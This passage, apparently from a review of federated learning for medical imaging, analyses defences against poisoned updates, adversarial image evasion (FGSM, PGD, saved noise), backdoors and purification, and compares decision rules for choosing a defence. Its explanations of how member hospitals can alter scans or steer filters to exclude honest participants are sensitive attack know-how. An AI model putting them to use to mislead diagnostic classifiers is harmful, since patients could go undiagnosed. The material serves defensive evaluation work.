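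Removing honest clients reduced this error, but the study does not report whether other diagnoses became less accurate. Without attackers, balanced accuracy fell by 0.4 points with one version and 2.6 with the other. The smaller drop may be due to chance. When there are no attackers, an ideal server that excludes exactly the attackers works the same as an undefended server, yet their results differ by 0.5 points.

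The experiment made the defence's task somewhat easier because the server judged the groups by their sensitivity for melanoma, the disease under attack. Xhemrishi and colleagues suggest monitoring every diagnosis instead, but two of the eight each make up only about 1% of the images, so a sample of 100 may well contain no case of one of them. The server also tested the groups only once, in the fifth of 40 rounds, so a hospital that behaved honestly until the sixth would have escaped detection. Repeating the test would guard against this, but a testing round requires about twice as much communication as an ordinary one.

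FedGT also reduced the damage from an untargeted attack in which hostile clients shifted every label by one. With five attackers, balanced accuracy was 42.6% without a defence, 52.3% with the geometric median, and 55.5% and 50.1% with the two versions of FedGT. Excluding all five attackers and no other clients would have given 58.9%.

This method is hard to use in a federation of six hospitals. Groups of two or three provide weak privacy, and if one hospital is an attacker, two thirds of the possible groups of four would include it.

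### Voting on each parameter

*FedSECA* criticises outlier filters, including distance-based outlier suppression, for treating unusual data as a sign of malice. Karthik Nandakumar is an author of both methods, so the criticism comes partly from the same group. FedSECA instead assesses each parameter separately, so a hospital can lose influence over some parameters and keep it over others.

The server first measures how often two hospitals move parameters in the same direction. For hospitals $k$ and $l$, the concordance $\omega_{kl}$ is the share of parameters on which their signs agree minus the share on which they differ. Each of the $K$ hospitals then gets a voting weight:

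$$\rho_k = \max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{l=1}^{K} \operatorname{sgn}(\omega_{kl})\right)$$

The sum includes the hospital's agreement with itself. In a federation of six, a hospital that mostly agrees with two others has three positive terms and three negative ones, so it has no vote. To get one, it needs to agree with at least three of the other five. The hospitals then vote on whether each parameter should rise or fall. The server limits the size of the values, drops some of them, and averages only those that match the result of the vote.

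This protects an unusual hospital better than exclusion does, because its values still count wherever it agrees with the majority. It may not protect the hospital's most distinctive contribution. If recognising a rare cancer requires raising a parameter that every other hospital's data would lower, the other hospitals will outvote the referral centre. Without an attack, the method's F1 score on Fed-ISIC2019 was a third below that of plain averaging, which is consistent with this concern, although dropping small values may also have contributed.

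### When the filter excludes an honest hospital

With five attackers relabelling melanomas, the threshold version of FedGT had a balanced accuracy of 54.9%, more than 5 points below the undefended model. Xhemrishi and colleagues attribute this to the removal of too many clients. The same version misclassified the smallest share of melanomas as moles, so a consortium that looked only at that measure would have chosen it without seeing its effect on the other diagnoses.

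Published detection figures can understate how often a defence flags honest clients. Karami and colleagues state that OptiGradTrust never flagged an honest client in their single-run test with noise, but they also report a recall of 100% and an F1 of 80%, which together imply a precision of 67%. With four hostile clients, that means it flagged about two honest clients in a typical round, or a third of the honest ones.

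Scores based on validation images can also rate an attacker too highly. In an experiment with enlarged updates, one hostile client had the highest possible Shapley value in every round because its data resembled the server's validation images. The honest clients' values were between 0.017 and 0.118 in the last round. Such scores could therefore rank a hostile hospital with typical patients above an honest hospital with rare cases.

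An attacker can also deliberately get an honest hospital excluded. *FedSECA* describes hostile clients that place their updates near those of one group of honest clients, which makes the remaining honest clients look like outliers. If four of six hospitals are general clinics, one is a referral centre and one is hostile, the hostile hospital only has to send an update similar to the clinics' updates. A filter that excludes the most distant update will then remove the referral centre's, and the attacker's will look normal.

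The two groups disagree about whether it is more important to avoid missed attackers or false alarms. Karami and colleagues penalise missed attackers more heavily, in a ratio of 3 to 2, because they consider them more dangerous in medicine. Xhemrishi and colleagues weight both errors equally in their tests, but write that a low false-alarm rate is crucial when clients' data differ.

For a small consortium, the second view is more convincing unless attacks are common. If one hospital in 100 is hostile, and a filter flags 90% of hostile hospitals and 5% of honest ones, then among 10,000 hospitals it would flag 90 of the 100 hostile ones and 495 of the 9,900 honest ones. About 85% of the flagged hospitals would be honest. Nobody knows the real share of hostile hospitals, but the lower it is, the higher the proportion of hospitals the filter excludes by mistake among all those it excludes.

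A filter's false alarms do not fall evenly across hospitals. A false-alarm rate of 5% could mean that the filter excludes every hospital from one round in 20, which would do little harm, or that it excludes one hospital in 20 from every round. Hospitals with unusual patients are the most likely to be excluded every time, since their data always differ from the rest. An evaluation should therefore run the filter without an attacker and report how often it excludes each hospital and the model's sensitivity at each one. Alkhunaizi and colleagues come close to this by plotting every client's weight in every round.

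A consortium can also limit the damage by investigating when the filter flags an update. The server could leave out the update for one round while someone at the hospital checks its labels and software, and readmit the hospital if nothing is wrong. Missing one round has little effect when training lasts for dozens. If the filter flags the same hospital again, the consortium has to decide whether the data are wrong or merely unusual, which requires someone who can look at the hospital's images.

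## Defences against images altered at diagnosis

A server that catches every false update can still produce a classifier that is open to evasion, in which someone alters an image just before the model reads it. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review of federated learning, notes that people sometimes mistake evasion for data poisoning because both manipulate data. One possible motive is fraud. *Exploring adversarial attacks in federated learning for medical imaging* (Darzi, Dubost and colleagues, 2023) suggests that someone could alter a scan so that an insurer's software confirms a tumour and approves the claim.

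### How a small change misleads a classifier

The attacker looks for the change $\delta$ to an image $x$ that makes the model's loss as large as possible, on the condition that no pixel changes by more than a limit $\epsilon$:

$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell(w; x + \delta, y)$$

Here $w$ stands for the model's parameters, $y$ is the correct diagnosis, and $\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty$ is the largest change to any pixel. On a brightness scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a limit of 8/255, or about 0.03, equals eight brightness levels in an ordinary digital image.

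Such small changes work because they add up. Suppose a model computes a score for melanoma by multiplying each of 50,000 pixels by a weight of $+0.01$ or $-0.01$ and adding the results. An attacker who shifts every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by $50{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 5$. If the score is the logarithm of the odds, this can lower the predicted probability of melanoma from 92% to 8%. Random noise of the same size would typically change the score by only about 0.02, because most of its effects cancel. Real networks are not linear, but *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites near-linear behaviour as one of the main explanations for their vulnerability.

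The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) makes the whole change in a single step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(w; x, y))$$

The gradient $\nabla_x \ell$ shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recalculates the gradient after each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(w; x^t, y))\right)$$

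If a pixel has changed by more than the limit, the operation $\Pi_\epsilon$ reduces the change to the limit. PGD usually starts from a random point within the limit.

A single-step attack such as FGSM is a weak test of a defence. Dong and colleagues trained an ordinary, centralised classifier to sort skin lesions into two classes and attacked it with a limit of 8/255. Accuracy fell from 64.9% to 34.5% under FGSM, to 12.8% under PGD with 20 steps, and to 1.6% under AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks. A single large step can also overshoot, so raising the limit can make FGSM less effective. On retinal photographs with four grades of disease, accuracy under FGSM was 9.2% with a limit of 4/255 but 20.4% with a limit of 8/255.

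Iterative tests can also be weak if the steps are too small. After $N$ steps of size $\alpha$, no pixel can have moved more than $N\alpha$ from its starting point, so a test with $N\alpha$ below $\epsilon$ may never reach the full change it nominally allows. This affects two of the medical studies below.

### What a participating hospital knows

An attacker needs the model to calculate the gradient. A hospital in the federation has a copy, but an outsider usually does not. Dong and colleagues measured the effect of this difference on a model that sorts skin lesions into three classes, with changes to the images limited to 4/255. Accuracy on unaltered images was 60.0%. It fell to 0.8% when PGD used the model itself, but only to 50.4% when the attacker had to prepare the images on a different model. An outsider who could submit images and see the answers reduced accuracy to 1.6%, but that attack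 took about 44 times as long as PGD. It also needs many queries, which the hospital running the model could notice, whereas a member can work on its own copy in private.

Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning*, analyse when an image that fools the attacker's model also fools a victim's. If $w_A$ and $w_V$ are the two models' parameters and $\iota$ limits how fast the loss can change with the parameters, then for an altered image $x'$

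$$\lvert \ell(w_A; x', y) - \ell(w_V; x', y) \rvert \le \iota \lVert w_A - w_V \rVert$$

When all hospitals install the same final model, the bound is zero, and an altered image that causes an error in the attacker's copy causes the same error at every hospital. Some federations let each hospital adapt the model to its own patients. Xiong and colleagues show that in this case the bound depends mainly on how much the hospitals' mixes of diagnoses differ. The bound is only an upper limit, so an attack may still transfer between hospitals with very different patients. The attacker can also be a former member that kept an old copy of the model.

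Darzi and colleagues ran the early medical experiments in 2023. They trained classifiers for two types of brain tumour (meningioma and glioma) on MRI scans, and for cancer on lymph-node slides, with three simulated clients. Each client took a turn as the attacker, with 100 test images per task. The attacker trained honestly and altered images only after training ended.

A companion paper, *The Hidden Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Medical Federated Learning* (Darzi, Dubost and colleagues, 2023), gave the attacker a further advantage. A member sees a new version of the shared model in every round, so it can refine a noise pattern against each of the last ten versions and save the result. At diagnosis, it adds this pattern to the image and takes a single PGD step. The table gives the share of images whose predicted label changed, averaged over the clients, with a limit of 0.05.

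| Images | Accuracy on unaltered images | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 40 steps | One step from saved noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meningioma | 84.1% | 27.5% | 33.0% | 63.9% |
| Glioma | 61.8% | 51.8% | 63.8% | 70.6% |
| Lymph-node slides | 77.0% | 61.0% | 82.3% | 90.9% |

The saved noise made the attack about 30 times faster than 40 ordinary steps, not counting the time spent refining the noise during training. However, the comparison favours the saved noise because the step size was 0.001. At that size, 20 steps could move a pixel by at most 0.02 and 40 steps by at most 0.04, both below the limit of 0.05. Larger steps might have narrowed the gap.

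An attacking client can also test an altered image on its own copy of the model and discard the image if it fails. Even without saved noise, 75% to 91% of the images that fooled the attacker's model also fooled the other clients' models, depending on the task and the attack. These figures count only images that the other clients' models had classified correctly before alteration.

Neither paper measures how often altered images cause disease to be missed. Both count any changed label as a successful attack, even when a healthy scan is relabelled as a tumour or a wrong diagnosis is corrected. Such corrections could be quite common with a glioma classifier that is wrong on 38% of unaltered images.

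### Adversarial training

The oldest defence that still works is to train the model on altered images with their correct labels. In a federation, this changes the training objective to

$$\min_w \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D_k}\left[\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell(w; x + \delta, y)\right]$$

where $D_k$ is the data of hospital $k$ and $n_k/n$ its share of the images. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimum is the defender's. *Novel Methods for Catheter and Guidewire Segmentation in X-ray Fluoroscopy* (2026), which applies federated learning to X-ray video, notes that the inner problem is intractable to solve exactly, so training relies on an approximate attack such as PGD.

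In each round, every hospital uses PGD to alter each batch of its own images against its current copy of the model. It then trains on the altered images, often together with the originals. The rest of the round is the same as in FedAvg. Communication does not increase, but ten PGD steps require ten extra gradient calculations for every batch, so training takes roughly eleven times as much computation, which may be more than a small hospital can provide.

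Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Dong and colleagues compared five versions of it on retinal photographs with two classes, again without federated learning. They used a PGD attack with a limit of 8/255.

| Training method | Unaltered images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.3% | 0.0% |
| HAT | 62.5% | 21.3% |
| TRADES | 62.1% | 25.8% |
| MPAdvT | 59.5% | 44.5% |
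| Standard adversarial training | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| MART | 55.0% | 49.2% |

The methods that do better on altered images mostly do worse on unaltered ones. MART looks the most robust, but its accuracy of 55% with two classes is close to chance, and a classifier whose output depends little on the image is naturally hard to fool. The loss of accuracy on unaltered images varies. On skin lesions with two classes, HAT scored 68.6% on unaltered images, compared with 64.9% for ordinary training, and raised accuracy on altered images from 12.8% to 25.7%. These results are accuracies, so they don't show whether the lost accuracy came from missed disease or false alarms.

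Adversarial training does not remove a member's advantage as an attacker, because every hospital still has the finished model. *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2022) therefore proposes pFedDef, which combines adversarial training with personalised models. In the version that later work adopted, each hospital combines the outputs of several shared networks, or experts, in proportions that suit its own data. The attacker's model then differs from the victim's, so fewer of the images altered to fool the first also fool the second. The paper leaves for future work the cases where hospitals have similar data or an attacker joins under several identities.

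*On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), a survey, reports that personalised adversarial training improves robustness by 60% but requires more computation. The 60% is probably a relative increase. *MedFedPure* (Karami, Nemati and colleagues, 2025) lists results on small colour photographs in which accuracy under attack is 30% with ordinary federated adversarial training and 48% with pFedDef, which is 60% higher. On unaltered photographs, pFedDef is less accurate, at 66% compared with 80%. Plain averaging scores 93% on unaltered photographs but 0% under attack. The attack took ten steps and limited the square root of the summed squared pixel changes to 0.1, instead of limiting the change to each pixel.

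### Adding noise to the model that hospitals receive

Another way to make the hospitals' models differ is to add random noise to them. Darzi, Sijtsema and van Ooijen (2023), in *Fed-Safe*, combine this with adversarial training at the server:

1. The hospitals train in the usual way, with some noise for privacy, and the server averages their models.
2. After the last round, the server uses the shared model to generate altered images.
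3. It retrains the shared model on ordinary and altered images together.
4. It adds separate Gaussian noise to each hospital's copy before sending it out.

After the server retrains the model, a hostile hospital calculates its gradient on a version that nobody else has. The hospitals avoid the extra computation of local adversarial training, but the server needs images to retrain on, and many consortia set up federated learning to avoid sharing images with a server.

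The tests used the same three tasks and number of clients as the earlier studies, with limits from 0.01 to 0.07. At the largest attack step, adding noise to adversarial training reduced the share of changed labels on meningioma scans from 27% to 15%, averaged over clients. Noise gave no benefit on lymph-node slides (34% compared with 32%), and the share for these slides rose from 54% to 65% on the attacker's own copy. These results make sense if the noise mainly stops altered images from transferring between models and does little to make any single model harder to fool. Two colluding hospitals could therefore remove part of the noise by averaging their copies.

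Fed-Safe defines accuracy on unaltered images as one of its measures but gives no values for it in its tables, which makes its best result hard to interpret. On glioma scans, the attack changed no labels in most settings. Darzi and colleagues call this a perfect defence, but a model that gave every patient the same diagnosis would achieve the same result. The study also counts changed labels rather than missed tumours, so the defence's clinical harm is unknown on both criteria. It reports that combining differential privacy with either form of training improves robustness but reduces accuracy, and it does not quantify that reduction.

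### Detecting and cleaning altered scans

MedFedPure leaves the shared training largely unchanged and checks each image at the hospital before diagnosis. Its classifier is based on pFedDef and combines three expert networks, weighting each according to the image. Two other networks protect the classifier.

The detector is a masked autoencoder, which learns to fill in missing parts of an image. During training, it sees unaltered brain scans with 75% of their patches hidden and learns to reconstruct the rest. At diagnosis, it reconstructs the new scan, and the average error over the $P$ patches is the suspicion score:

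$$s(x) = \frac{1}{P} \sum_{p=1}^{P} \lVert x_p - \hat{x}_p \rVert^2$$

Here $x_p$ is a patch of the scan and $\hat{x}_p$ is its reconstruction. An altered scan should be harder to reconstruct because the detector's training data contained nothing like it.

If the score is high, a diffusion model cleans the scan. It adds random noise, then removes it in small steps, as it learned to do with unaltered scans. The noise masks the attacker's pattern, and removing it should restore only what a normal scan would contain. The higher the score, the more noise the model adds and removes. The classifier then reads the cleaned scan, while scans with low scores go to it directly.

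Cleaning carries a clinical risk. After 100 of the 1,000 noise steps in MedFedPure's schedule, the added noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32, roughly 20 times the largest change the attacker could make to a pixel in the study's test. Noise at that level would hide a faint sign of disease as well as the attacker's changes, and the diffusion model might replace that sign with healthy-looking tissue. Dong and colleagues warn that cleaning is riskier for medical images than for ordinary photographs because the features needed for a diagnosis often occupy only a few pixels.

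The main test used Br35H, a public collection of 3,000 brain scans with and without tumours, and ten simulated clients. The attack was PGD with seven steps and a perturbation limit of 0.015.

| Method | Unaltered scans | Altered scans |
|---|---|---|
| pFedDef | 98.33% | 49.50% |
| MedFedPure | 97.67% | 87.33% |

Accuracy on unaltered images is only 0.66 points lower than with pFedDef. The gain under attack is large, but the 49.50% figure is for another defence, and the study reports no result for an undefended model on these scans.

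The attack was also weaker than one a member hospital could mount. Karami and colleagues used only the classifier's gradient to create it, and they leave attacks adapted to the detector and purifier to future work. A hospital that has all three networks could search for a change that misleads the classifier and also keeps the reconstruction error low, so that the scan never reaches the purifier. The 87.33% accuracy was measured only against an attacker who does not know about the defence.

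It is also unclear how the detector produced such a large gain. It ranks brain scans by score and flags the top 18% rather than using a fixed threshold. If every test scan was altered, as the study's definition of accuracy under attack implies, 82% of them reached the classifier uncleaned. Cleaning the rest perfectly could add at most 18 points, raising pFedDef's 49.50% to 67.5%. The other 20 points must have come from a more robust classifier or from a different way of flagging scans in the test. Results with the detector and purifier switched off would settle this, but the study reports none.

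A clinic could not use the ranking as described, because patients arrive one at a time. It would have to set a threshold from earlier scans. If it kept flagging 18% of scans, it would clean that share even if there were no attacks. MedFedPure also trains the detector and the diffusion model on a whole dataset before federated training begins, but in a real federation nobody has the whole dataset.

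MedFedPure's evaluation reports accuracy but not sensitivity for tumours. If half of the test scans contained tumours, a model with 87.33% accuracy under attack could have found all of them or missed about a quarter.

### Correcting the model's reading at test time

Fime, Samiha and colleagues (2026), in *Secure yet fragile*, tested two lighter defences on a newer kind of classifier, the vision-language model CLIP. CLIP turns the image and a written description of each diagnosis into lists of numbers called embeddings, then predicts the diagnosis whose embedding best matches the image's. Five simulated clients trained only a small final part of the model, while the large image encoder stayed frozen.

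The images came from three MedMNIST collections: organs on CT scans (OrganMNIST), bowel tissue (PathMNIST) and kidney cells (TissueMNIST). The study compared FedAvg with three alternatives. FedProx penalises clients whose parameters move far from the shared model, FedBN keeps each client's batch-normalisation layers local, and FedPer does the same with the final classification layer.

Both defences work on the finished model without retraining:

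- Test-time counter-attack adds a little random noise to the image and measures how far the embedding moves. Altered images tend to move unusually little. If that happens, the defence takes two gradient steps that push the embedding away from where it started, and then classifies the image.
- CLIPure leaves the pixels alone and adjusts the embedding step by step until it looks more like the embedding of an unaltered image.

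The counter-attack makes a diagnosis take about 1.2 times as long, and CLIPure about 1.8 times.

Fime and colleagues limited the change to each image to 0.01, 0.03 or 0.05. By their measure of visual similarity, a change of 0.05 is visible in all three collections, and a change of 0.03 is also visible in the kidney cells. The table gives accuracy under PGD with a limit of 0.03, and the attack success rate with the counter-attack switched on.

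| Dataset and method | No attack | Attack, no defence | With counter-attack | With CLIPure | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organs, FedAvg | 90.1% | 64.4% | 20.0% | 63.3% | 24.2% |
| Organs, FedProx | 76.1% | 0.1% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 94.8% |
| Organs, FedBN | 72.9% | 0.0% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 97.5% |
| Organs, FedPer | 40.8% | 0.0% | 5.7% | 34.3% | 85.2% |
| Bowel tissue, FedAvg | 84.7% | 20.3% | 26.4% | 24.6% | 62.5% |
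| Bowel tissue, FedProx | 75.5% | 0.2% | 8.3% | 0.1% | 94.9% |
| Bowel tissue, FedBN | 72.9% | 0.0% | 17.3% | 0.0% | 96.9% |
| Bowel tissue, FedPer | 75.8% | 0.0% | 16.7% | 40.7% | 86.0% |

Fime and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that test-time correction helps FedAvg and FedProx more than FedBN and FedPer, for which attack success often exceeds 90%. FedAvg has the lowest attack success with correction, but it also had the lowest without a defence. FedProx with correction is about as vulnerable as FedBN. On bowel tissue, the counter-attack adds 17 points for FedBN and FedPer, compared with 6 for FedAvg and 8 for FedProx. FedPer with CLIPure has the largest gains in the table.

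On the organ scans, the counter-attack defence lowers FedAvg's accuracy under attack from 64.4% to 20.0%. The study does not report accuracy on unaltered images with either defence switched on, but it can be roughly estimated. Without a defence, the attack succeeded on 26.4% of images, and reducing the original 90.1% accuracy by that share gives 66%, close to the measured 64.4%. With the counter-attack, the attack succeeded on 24.2% of images, so working backwards from 20.0% implies an accuracy of about 26% on unaltered scans. If so, the defence reduced accuracy far more than the attack did. For CLIPure, the estimate is about 84%, some 6 points below the original.

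FedAvg with the counter-attack scored exactly 32.07% on the kidney cells under all four types of attack at all three strengths. These identical scores suggest that the model assigned every image to the same class.

The iterative attacks were also weaker than their limits allowed. With a limit of 0.03, PGD took ten steps of 0.001, so it could move a pixel by only 0.01 from its starting point. This may explain why the single-step FGSM, which always uses the full limit, reduced FedAvg's accuracy on organs to 56.3%, while PGD left it at 64.4%. A stronger iterative attack would probably have lowered FedAvg's accuracy further. Fime and colleagues also used the same attacks with and without the defences, so the results are weak evidence of how the defences would perform against an attacker who knows about them.

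The ranking of the federated methods also depends on whether the encoder is frozen. When the clients trained the whole network on the organ scans, FedBN became the most robust method, with 89.3% accuracy under PGD at the largest limit. FedAvg scored 5.2% even at the smallest limit. The attack success rate against it was only 8.8% at that limit, so its training had probably failed before any attack. Full training was about four times slower, which is one reason the main experiments used a frozen encoder.

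This study also does not report how often the models miss disease. It gives recall only for unaltered images, and the recall figures almost exactly match the accuracy figures for every method and dataset. Averaging each class's recall in proportion to its size would produce this match, but such an average does not show how often a model misses any particular disease.

### Why one kind of defence does not cover the other attack

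Fime and colleagues also ran a separate backdoor test. The figures below are for the weakest of three attack settings.

| Method | Bowel tissue: accuracy before and after poisoning | Backdoor success | Kidney cells: accuracy before and after poisoning | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 84.7% → 18.7% | 99.93% | 59.0% → 32.1% | 100% |
| FedProx | 75.5% → 76.0% | 50.7% | 46.0% → 45.0% | 99.8% |
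| FedBN | 72.9% → 39.5% | 49.1% | 41.7% → 41.2% | 99.6% |
| FedPer | 75.8% → 82.2% | 9.4% | 46.0% → 32.1% | 100% |

The backdoor succeeded most often against FedAvg, at 99.93% and 100%, but the poisoned models no longer work. On kidney cells, accuracy is again exactly 32.07%, so the model may be giving the attacker's diagnosis to every image, with or without a trigger, and any hospital that tested it would notice. The kidney-cell results for FedProx and FedBN are more worrying, because the backdoor worked almost every time while accuracy barely changed.

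On bowel tissue, the methods' ranking against the backdoor is almost the reverse of their ranking under evasion. FedAvg had the highest accuracy on altered images and the worst backdoor result. FedPer had no accuracy left under PGD, but it kept the backdoor's success below 12% in all settings because its encoder is frozen and its final layer is local, so clients exchange almost nothing that a hostile client could corrupt. That makes the backdoor's 100% success against FedPer on kidney cells puzzling, though the model there may be another that gives only one answer.

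The mechanisms explain why such reversals are possible. In the experiments of Darzi and colleagues, the attacker sent only honest updates, so screening updates could not have stopped the attack. They conclude that security during training does not ensure safety once the model is in use. The names of attacks can obscure this difference. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* describes a defence that keeps its accuracy under PGD and FGSM, but it works by excluding suspicious clients, so it cannot check a patient's scan at diagnosis.

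Adversarial training takes the recorded labels as correct. If a hostile hospital labels melanomas as moles, the min-max formula trains the model to classify them as moles even when someone changes the pixels slightly. The training also covers only pixel changes up to the limit $\epsilon$. A backdoor trigger such as a white square in the corner changes a few pixels by far more than 0.03, so adversarial training offers no guarantee against it. A detector like MedFedPure's might flag the square, but MedFedPure lists backdoor triggers among the threats still to be tested.

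The two kinds of defence can conflict. If only one hospital can run adversarial training, its updates will differ from the others' because it trains on different images. A filter that rejects unusual updates may then exclude that hospital's updates, which are the only ones making the model harder to fool.

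## Choosing a defence when the criteria conflict

A consortium that tests several defences will often find that none is best on every criterion. In the FedGT experiments with five hostile clients, the version that misclassified the fewest melanomas as moles also had the lowest balanced accuracy. The consortium can discard any defence that is no better than another on any criterion and worse on at least one. It can also set a minimum level of safety, or combine the criteria in a weighted score. These rules can lead to different choices from the same results.

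Suppose a consortium tests four options on photographs of skin lesions. It measures balanced accuracy without an attack, sensitivity for melanoma after a hostile hospital has trained on reversed labels, and the attack success rate in a separate backdoor test. The figures are invented.

| Option | Balanced accuracy | Sensitivity under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 80% | 45% | 60% |
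| Filter | 79% | 74% | 20% |
| Median | 76% | 78% | 25% |
| Heavy noise | 70% | 72% | 22% |

With heavy noise, the server adds random numbers to the average of the updates to drown out a backdoor.

### Discarding dominated options

One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The filter dominates heavy noise because it has higher balanced accuracy, higher sensitivity and a lower attack success rate. If only these three criteria matter, the consortium has no reason to choose heavy noise, however it weights them. Dominance is the least controversial of the three rules because nobody has to decide how much accuracy a missed melanoma is worth.

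However, it rarely settles the choice. Three options remain in the example, including no defence. The undefended model misses 55% of melanomas under attack, but it stays on the list because its balanced accuracy is the highest by one point. Adding criteria usually makes this worse, since a poor option can stay on the list by scoring best on any one of them.

One defence can also appear to dominate another by chance. If the test set has 100 melanomas, the filter found 74 and heavy noise found 72. Two different patients could have reversed that order, and heavy noise would then have stayed on the list. A consortium should keep an option that loses by so little until a larger test confirms the difference.

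### Setting a minimum for safety

A safety floor excludes every option that falls below a chosen level on a critical measure. Only the median meets a floor of 75% for sensitivity under attack, and no option meets a floor of 80%.

The main argument for a floor is that good results on other criteria cannot compensate for a dangerous one. A weighted score would still rank one of four unacceptable defences first, whereas a floor would rule out all four, and the consortium would know to look for a better defence or keep the model out of the clinic.

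The main argument against a floor is that it can reject a defence over a very small shortfall in sensitivity. The filter misses the 75% floor by one point, although it has better balanced accuracy and a lower attack success rate than the median. Few tests can measure sensitivity to within one point. With 100 melanomas, the 95% confidence interval is 64.6% to 81.6% for the filter and 68.9% to 85.0% for the median, so the median's true sensitivity could also be below the floor. If the consortium required the whole interval to lie above 75%, an observed sensitivity of 78% would pass only with about 800 melanomas in the test set, far more than a small hospital could supply.

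The consortium also has to choose the sensitivity floor. One defensible starting point is the sensitivity each hospital could achieve by training on its own images alone, since a hospital has little clinical reason to use a shared model that misses more cancers. As with harm weights, the consortium should set the floor before it sees the results, because raising it from 74% to 75% is enough to rule out the filter.

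A minimum sensitivity under attack is easier to meet if the test uses a weaker attack. A consortium also needs to set a minimum sensitivity without an attack, because most patients will probably receive their diagnoses when there is no attack.

### Computing a weighted score

A weighted score adds up the criteria after turning them all in the same direction. If $A$ is balanced accuracy, $R$ is sensitivity under attack and $B$ is the attack success rate, all in per cent, the score is

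$$S = w_A A + w_R R + w_B (100 - B)$$

where the three weights add up to one.

| Option | Equal weights | Weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 55.0 | 51.0 |
| Filter | 77.7 | 76.2 |
| Median | 76.3 | 77.0 |
| Heavy noise | 73.3 | 72.8 |

The filter ranks first when the criteria have equal weights, but the median ranks first when sensitivity has a weight of 0.6. If the other two criteria share the remaining weight equally, the ranking changes when the weight of sensitivity passes one half.

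A weighted score uses all the results, ranks every option and doesn't reject a defence for narrowly missing a minimum. The consortium also has to state its priorities, so others can dispute them. With weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, for example, one point of sensitivity under attack is worth three points of balanced accuracy. Clinicians can judge that trade-off more easily than a weight of 0.6.

The weights can only be interpreted together with the scale of each criterion. Some analysts first rescale each criterion so that the worst option gets 0 and the best gets 100. With the same weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the filter then scores 90.7 and the median 89.5, so rescaling alone changes the winner. This happens because rescaling stretches the ten-point range of balanced accuracy much more than the 33-point range of sensitivity. Rescaling also makes the scores depend on which options are compared.

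Criteria can also overlap. If a backdoor is designed to make the model classify melanomas as moles, each success lowers sensitivity on the triggered images and raises the attack success rate, so a score that included both would count the same missed cancers twice.

A score is probably most useful for choosing among defences that already meet the minimum safety requirements. If a small change in the weights reverses the ranking, the consortium should report a near-tie and consider cost or ease of use.

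### How likely an attack has to be

None of the three rules asks how often attacks happen. Yet a defence's cost in clean accuracy affects the diagnosis of patients every day, whereas its benefit arises only if there is an attack or a fault. Expected harm accounts for this. If $q$ is the probability that an attack or fault affects the model, and $H_D$ is the harm to patients with defence $D$, then

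$$\mathbb{E}[H_D] = (1-q)\,H_D^{\text{clean}} + q\,H_D^{\text{att}}$$

Suppose a defence causes extra harm $c$ when nothing goes wrong and prevents harm $b$ when something does. It reduces expected harm if

$$q > \frac{c}{c+b}$$

The four-option example needs one more set of invented figures, the number of melanomas missed without an attack. The table assumes 1,000 lesions, 100 of them melanomas.

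| Option | Missed without attack | Missed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 10 | 55 |
| Filter | 11 | 26 |
| Median | 14 | 22 |
| Heavy noise | 20 | 28 |

In normal use, the filter misses one more melanoma than no defence, but under attack it misses 29 fewer, so it is the better choice if the probability of an attack is above 1/30, or 3.3%. The median misses three more than the filter in normal use and four fewer under attack, so it becomes the best choice only if that probability is above 3/7, or 43%. A consortium that gave sensitivity under attack a weight of 0.6 would choose the median, perhaps without realising that this choice minimises missed melanomas only if attacks are nearly as common as normal operation.

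The inputs to this calculation are uncertain. Nobody knows $q$, and a small change in it can reverse the decision. If each of six hospitals independently has a 1% chance of being hostile or faulty, the chance that at least one of them is comes to 5.9%, and the filter is worthwhile. Halving each hospital's chance to 0.5% lowers the total to 3.0%, which is too low to justify the filter. A consortium can still judge whether $q$ is above or below the break-even value, which is easier than estimating it exactly.

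The harm under attack depends on what the attacker does. A backdoor harms only patients whose images carry the trigger, while reversed labels can affect everyone. If several kinds of attack are plausible, the formula needs a probability and a harm for each. The choice of defence may also change these probabilities, because an attacker who knows the consortium uses a median can pick an attack that works against medians.

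The choice also depends on how quickly the hospitals detect an attack. Suppose they notice it a tenth of the way through the model's planned period of use and then switch to a clean version. Over the whole period, an attack leads to 14.5 missed melanomas per 1,000 lesions without a defence and 12.5 with the filter. The filter's advantage under attack falls from 29 missed melanomas per 1,000 lesions to 2, and its break-even probability rises from 3.3% to 33%. Good monitoring can therefore replace some of the protection that a defence provides, at least against attacks that monitoring can detect.

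Malkani's measured skin-lesion results can be used to estimate roughly how likely an attack must be to justify a robust rule. One attacker lowered balanced accuracy by an average of 9.4 points under equal-weight averaging and by 2.2 to 5.5 points under the robust rules. Without an attack, centred clipping lowered it by only 0.2 points, so this rule would raise expected balanced accuracy if the probability of an attack were above roughly 3% to 5%. The median lowered it by 5.3 points without an attack and would need a probability of at least 74%. These thresholds assume every centre is equally likely to attack and use balanced accuracy as a proxy for harm. They apply only to a consortium that already gives its hospitals equal weight.

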